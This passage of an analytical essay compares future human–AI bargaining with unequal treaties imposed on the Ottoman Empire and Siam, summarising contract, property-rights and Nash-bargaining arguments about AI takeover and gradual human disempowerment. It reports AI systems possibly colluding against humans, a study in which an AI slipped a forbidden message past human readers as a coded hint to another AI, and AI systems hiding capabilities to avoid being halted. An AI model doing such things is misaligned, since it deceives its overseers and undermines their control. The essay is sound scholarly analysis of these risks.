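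Salib and Goldstein argue that a peace treaty between humans and AI systems would not solve this, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening AI systems with punishment would add little, since they already expect humans to shut them down. A promise not to shut them down would not be credible either, because humans could break it later.

Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary commercial contracts instead. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off by 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and can keep trading. For this to work, AI systems would also need the right to own property and to sue anyone who damaged them. Otherwise humans could take back whatever they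 had given in exchange. Salib and Goldstein compare this with Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants and foreigners became reluctant to trade with the other merchants.

The model depends on both sides being very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total. Trade beats attack only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per exchange. Two parties could easily meet this condition if they traded every minute, but not if they traded once a year.

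Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome in their model, because a party that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Contract rights therefore make peace possible, but each side may still attack out of fear of the other.

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, the groups could still harm one another. Egypt's heavy trade with Britain did not stop British warships from bombarding Alexandria in 1882.

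Arbel and colleagues propose fitting AI systems into existing law through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate identifying the corporation. The AI managers would need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and would lose some of both if the corporation broke the law, so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. Managers who shared control with AI systems that had other goals would risk losing the corporation's assets, so the surviving A-corps should each have fairly consistent goals. That would also help show who had made a promise.

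### Why the law might not hold

Hanson's argument requires that one law apply to everybody, and the Ottoman Empire did not get this from the Treaty of Paris. European states had strong reasons to obey their law among themselves, but this didn't make them apply it to the sultan.

The European powers rarely denied the sultan's rights outright. He remained Egypt's overlord on paper for thirty-two years after British troops occupied it. AI systems could similarly leave humans as the registered owners of land and shares while other rules, such as those on taxes or access to electricity, made those holdings worth little. Legal membership still had some value for the Ottoman government, which used it to argue its case and take part in conferences. Legal standing among AI systems might likewise give humans more time.

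The capitulations suggest another danger. Strong sultans granted them as favours, but European governments came to treat them as permanent rights. If humans gave AI systems the right to own property and sue, they too would be doing so while they were still the stronger party. Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to keep the bargain because both benefit from it, but the Ottoman case is a reason to ask which side could change the terms later.

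Courts and legislatures might also stop serving humans without anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, summarizes their view that they stop doing so once machines do the work. A government that drew its revenue from automated firms would have less reason to listen to voters and could change property laws through ordinary legislation.

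*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how human authority could become a formality. In its scenario, institutions treat human deliberation as slow and costly, so they hand decisions to machines. With less practice, people lose the knowledge they would need to challenge those decisions. They still vote and approve budgets, but their authority is largely nominal, much like the sultan's in Egypt. The paper relies on argument and simulation, so it describes a possible outcome without showing that it is likely.

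AI systems may not need human courts. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that superintelligences may be able to cooperate in ways that humans cannot. A Foresight Institute chapter describes one way this might happen. Human partners cannot see into each other's minds, so they rely on contracts, reputation and the threat of lawsuits, whereas two AI programs might read each other's code and each prove how the other would act. The chapter cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that such programs could cooperate where theory usually predicts they would not, and it warns that AI systems could "out-cooperate" humans by making binding commitments.

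This weakens Hanson's argument more than Salib and Goldstein's. If AI systems could keep the peace among themselves by inspecting each other's code, they would lose little by letting human courts decay. They might even develop their own standard of civilization that included readable code, a requirement humans could not meet through legal reform.

Humans might get around this by acting through their own AI programs. The Foresight chapter gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each instruct an open-source program to deliver its share of a project once the other's arrives. Because the programs are open source, each person can check in advance what the other's will do. Siam also acted through others when it hired Harvard lawyers, but it could choose them from a country it did not suspect of wanting its territory. An AI adviser's loyalty would be harder to judge. In a study the chapter describes,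 an AI system that was forbidden to reveal bad news about Microsoft mentioned clouds on the horizon when someone asked about the company's shares. The hint meant little to human readers, but another AI system understood it and changed its investment advice.

### What a weaker party gets from a bargain

If law depends on what each side would lose without it, what can a weaker party expect from a bargain? In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail, and neither will accept less. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

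Suppose two parties can share 100 if they agree. Without a deal, the weaker would get 20 and the stronger 40, so an agreement creates an extra 40. If they split this extra evenly, the weaker party gets 40 and the stronger 60. Each gains 20 from the deal, and the product of their gains is 400. Any other division gives a smaller product. At 45 and 55, for example, the gains are 25 and 15, and their product is 375.

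The weaker party's share falls as the stronger party's fallback improves, although the weaker party's own fallback remains 20:

| Stronger party's fallback | Extra created by a deal | Weaker party gets | Stronger party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 70 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

In the last row, the weaker party gets no more than it would without a deal. Above 80, the stronger party prefers no deal. The calculation does not include fairness or need.

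Something similar happened in the treaty negotiations. In 1894 Japan could still offer Britain access to its closed interior, while the Ottomans had little left to offer. At Lausanne the Allies' alternative to an agreement was another war in Anatolia, which they did not want, and İsmet obtained good terms.

A stronger party can also make the other's fallback worse. Suppose the party with a fallback of 40 can credibly threaten to ruin the other, which lowers the weaker party's fallback from 20 to 0. The extra from a deal is now 60, and an even split gives the weaker party 30 and the stronger 70. The weaker party gets 10 less than before, even though the stronger party never carries out the threat. Bowring made this kind of threat when he proposed to keep his warship anchored in front of his lodgings.

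Mohseni bases his argument on the difference between this fallback and what the weaker party had before the two met. Suppose the weaker party had 35. Both sides peacefully accept an agreement that gives it 30 because refusing would be worse for each of them, but the weaker party would have been better off if the stronger one had never appeared.

### How long would humans have leverage?

Mohseni sorts hopes for a good relationship with very capable AI into three kinds, one of which is that humans stay needed. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a party that is worse at everything can still sell work that the better party has no time to do. But Smith allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable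 to starve humans to make more AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks people will always value other people.

Others hope that AI will stay subordinate because humans set its goals, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects. Mohseni treats Hanson's reliance on law as a variant of this view. Still others think the outcome depends entirely on whether AI systems care about humans. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects AI to replace humans unless it looks after them as a mother does her baby.

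Mohseni doubts that humans can remain needed, in charge or protected by law unless AI systems also care about them. In his model, "caring" means acting as if human welfare counted for something alongside the system's own goal. He makes no claim about what AI systems feel.

In his model, the share of resources that an AI system with no such care would leave to humans depends on how much of its output it would lose without them. A system that could produce 70 percent of its output alone would give up at most 30 percent of the resources to keep human help. If humans needed 20 percent to live as well as they did before AI, both sides could gain from an agreement, provided that 20 percent was also enough to keep human workers and institutions going. If the system could produce 85 percent alone, it would offer at most 15 percent, less than humans needed.

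Humans could make up the difference if they were able to damage the system. In the last example, they would need to be able to destroy more than 5 percent of what it could produce. But Mohseni measures this against the system's output, so a given amount of damage counts for less as the system grows more productive. He writes the condition as

$$x_h < 1 - \theta + \gamma$$

where $x_h$ is the share that humans need, $\theta$ is the fraction of its output that the system could produce without them, and $\gamma$ is the fraction that they could destroy. When $\theta$ reaches 1 and $\gamma$ falls to zero, the system leaves nothing to humans that it could use itself.

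Meeting the condition makes a good agreement possible but does not guarantee one. An AI system with strong bargaining power would pay humans only enough to keep them working, which could be less than they had before. If several groups of humans could supply the same thing, the system could make them compete until each got no more than it would without an agreement. Mohseni concludes that leverage belongs to whoever controls something AI systems cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. The rest of humanity would depend on how that group treated them. The historical cases give some reason to worry, because the Ainu did not gain equal treatment when Japan did.

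Mohseni gives a similar answer to the proposals of Hanson and of Salib and Goldstein. Trade restrains an AI system only while trading is worth more to it than breaking the agreement, and the gains from trade shrink as it stops needing humans. A law could bind it after that only if something enforced the law. That would be either another AI system, whose attitude to humans would matter, or a constraint inside the system itself, which is a way of making it care about humans. Salib and Goldstein partly anticipate this objection. They accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to offer, but think that point may be further off than many expect.

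Care for humans might not last either. Suppose some AI systems leave a tenth of their resources to humans and others keep everything. If systems multiply in proportion to what they keep, Mohseni calculates that the selfish ones spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the generous ones give away. If monitors caught half of the selfish systems, they would have to confiscate at least a fifth of the resources of each one they caught. Monitors that were AI systems themselves would become less reliable as selfish systems spread among them.

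All this depends on assumptions that Mohseni states but does not prove. He assumes that AI systems will come to need humans less, though new kinds of human work might keep appearing, and that humans will become less able to harm them. He also finds that AI systems must care about humans almost perfectly only if their goals are insatiable, so that they always want more resources. A system with limited goals might need few resources to satisfy humans. If it could get what it wanted without taking anything from humans, they could keep what they have without bargaining. Siam did not have this option, because foreign merchants wanted its rice and its trade.

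Mohseni compares the human position with that of horses in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half once people had tractors and cars. Domestic animals that are still useful survive on their owners' terms. Countries like Japan are a more hopeful comparison because, unlike horses, they could improve their fallback position by building an army. Mohseni's model contains no equivalent of Japan's naval programme, and it would describe the human position less well if human enhancement worked.

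Mohseni advises people to bargain early, while they can still halt the development of more independent AI systems, because a later agreement would reflect the systems' greater power. Making the terms last is difficult, as the Porte found with the guarantee of April 1856. Mohseni also warns against a rule that halts any AI system above a certain capability. Every capable system that wanted to continue would then have a reason to hide what it could do, whether or not it cared about humans, and people could no longer use tests to decide when to stop.

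### Could rivalry among AI systems help?

The Foresight chapter suggests that AI systems might hold one another in check, much as Britain and France did around Siam. If no single system is much larger than the rest, each has an interest in keeping rules that let it trade with the others, and together they can restrain any that turns to force. The chapter models this on the United States Constitution, which sets institutions against one another instead of relying on any of them to be good.

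Mohseni considers a different kind of competition, in which several AI systems bid for human help. If each could produce 70 percent of its output alone, they would bid until humans received the other 30 percent, the full value of their help. If each could produce 95 percent alone, the bidding would stop at 5 percent. Competition increases what humans receive for their help but cannot make the AI systems need it. He adds that copies of one model, or systems run by one company, might bargain as a single party.

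Siam is a partial exception. In 1896 Britain and France each mainly wanted to keep the other out of the central plain, rather than to win Siamese help. By inference, an AI system with no use for humans might still defend land or power stations in human hands to keep a rival from seizing them. Humans would then have some protection that did not depend on being useful, at least while the rivals were roughly equal; Korea lost that kind of protection after Japan defeated Russia.

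The protection would probably be partial, as it was for Siam, which lost land outside the area that Britain and France had agreed to leave alone. AI systems that could verify one another's promises might reach such agreements faster than Britain and France did. They could also unite against humans where their interests agreed, as rival European powers repeatedly united to defend their courts in the Ottoman Empire.

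Rivalry among AI systems might also divide humans. The systems could sign people up by offering protection or income, much as French consuls registered residents of Siam, and human governments would then represent fewer people.
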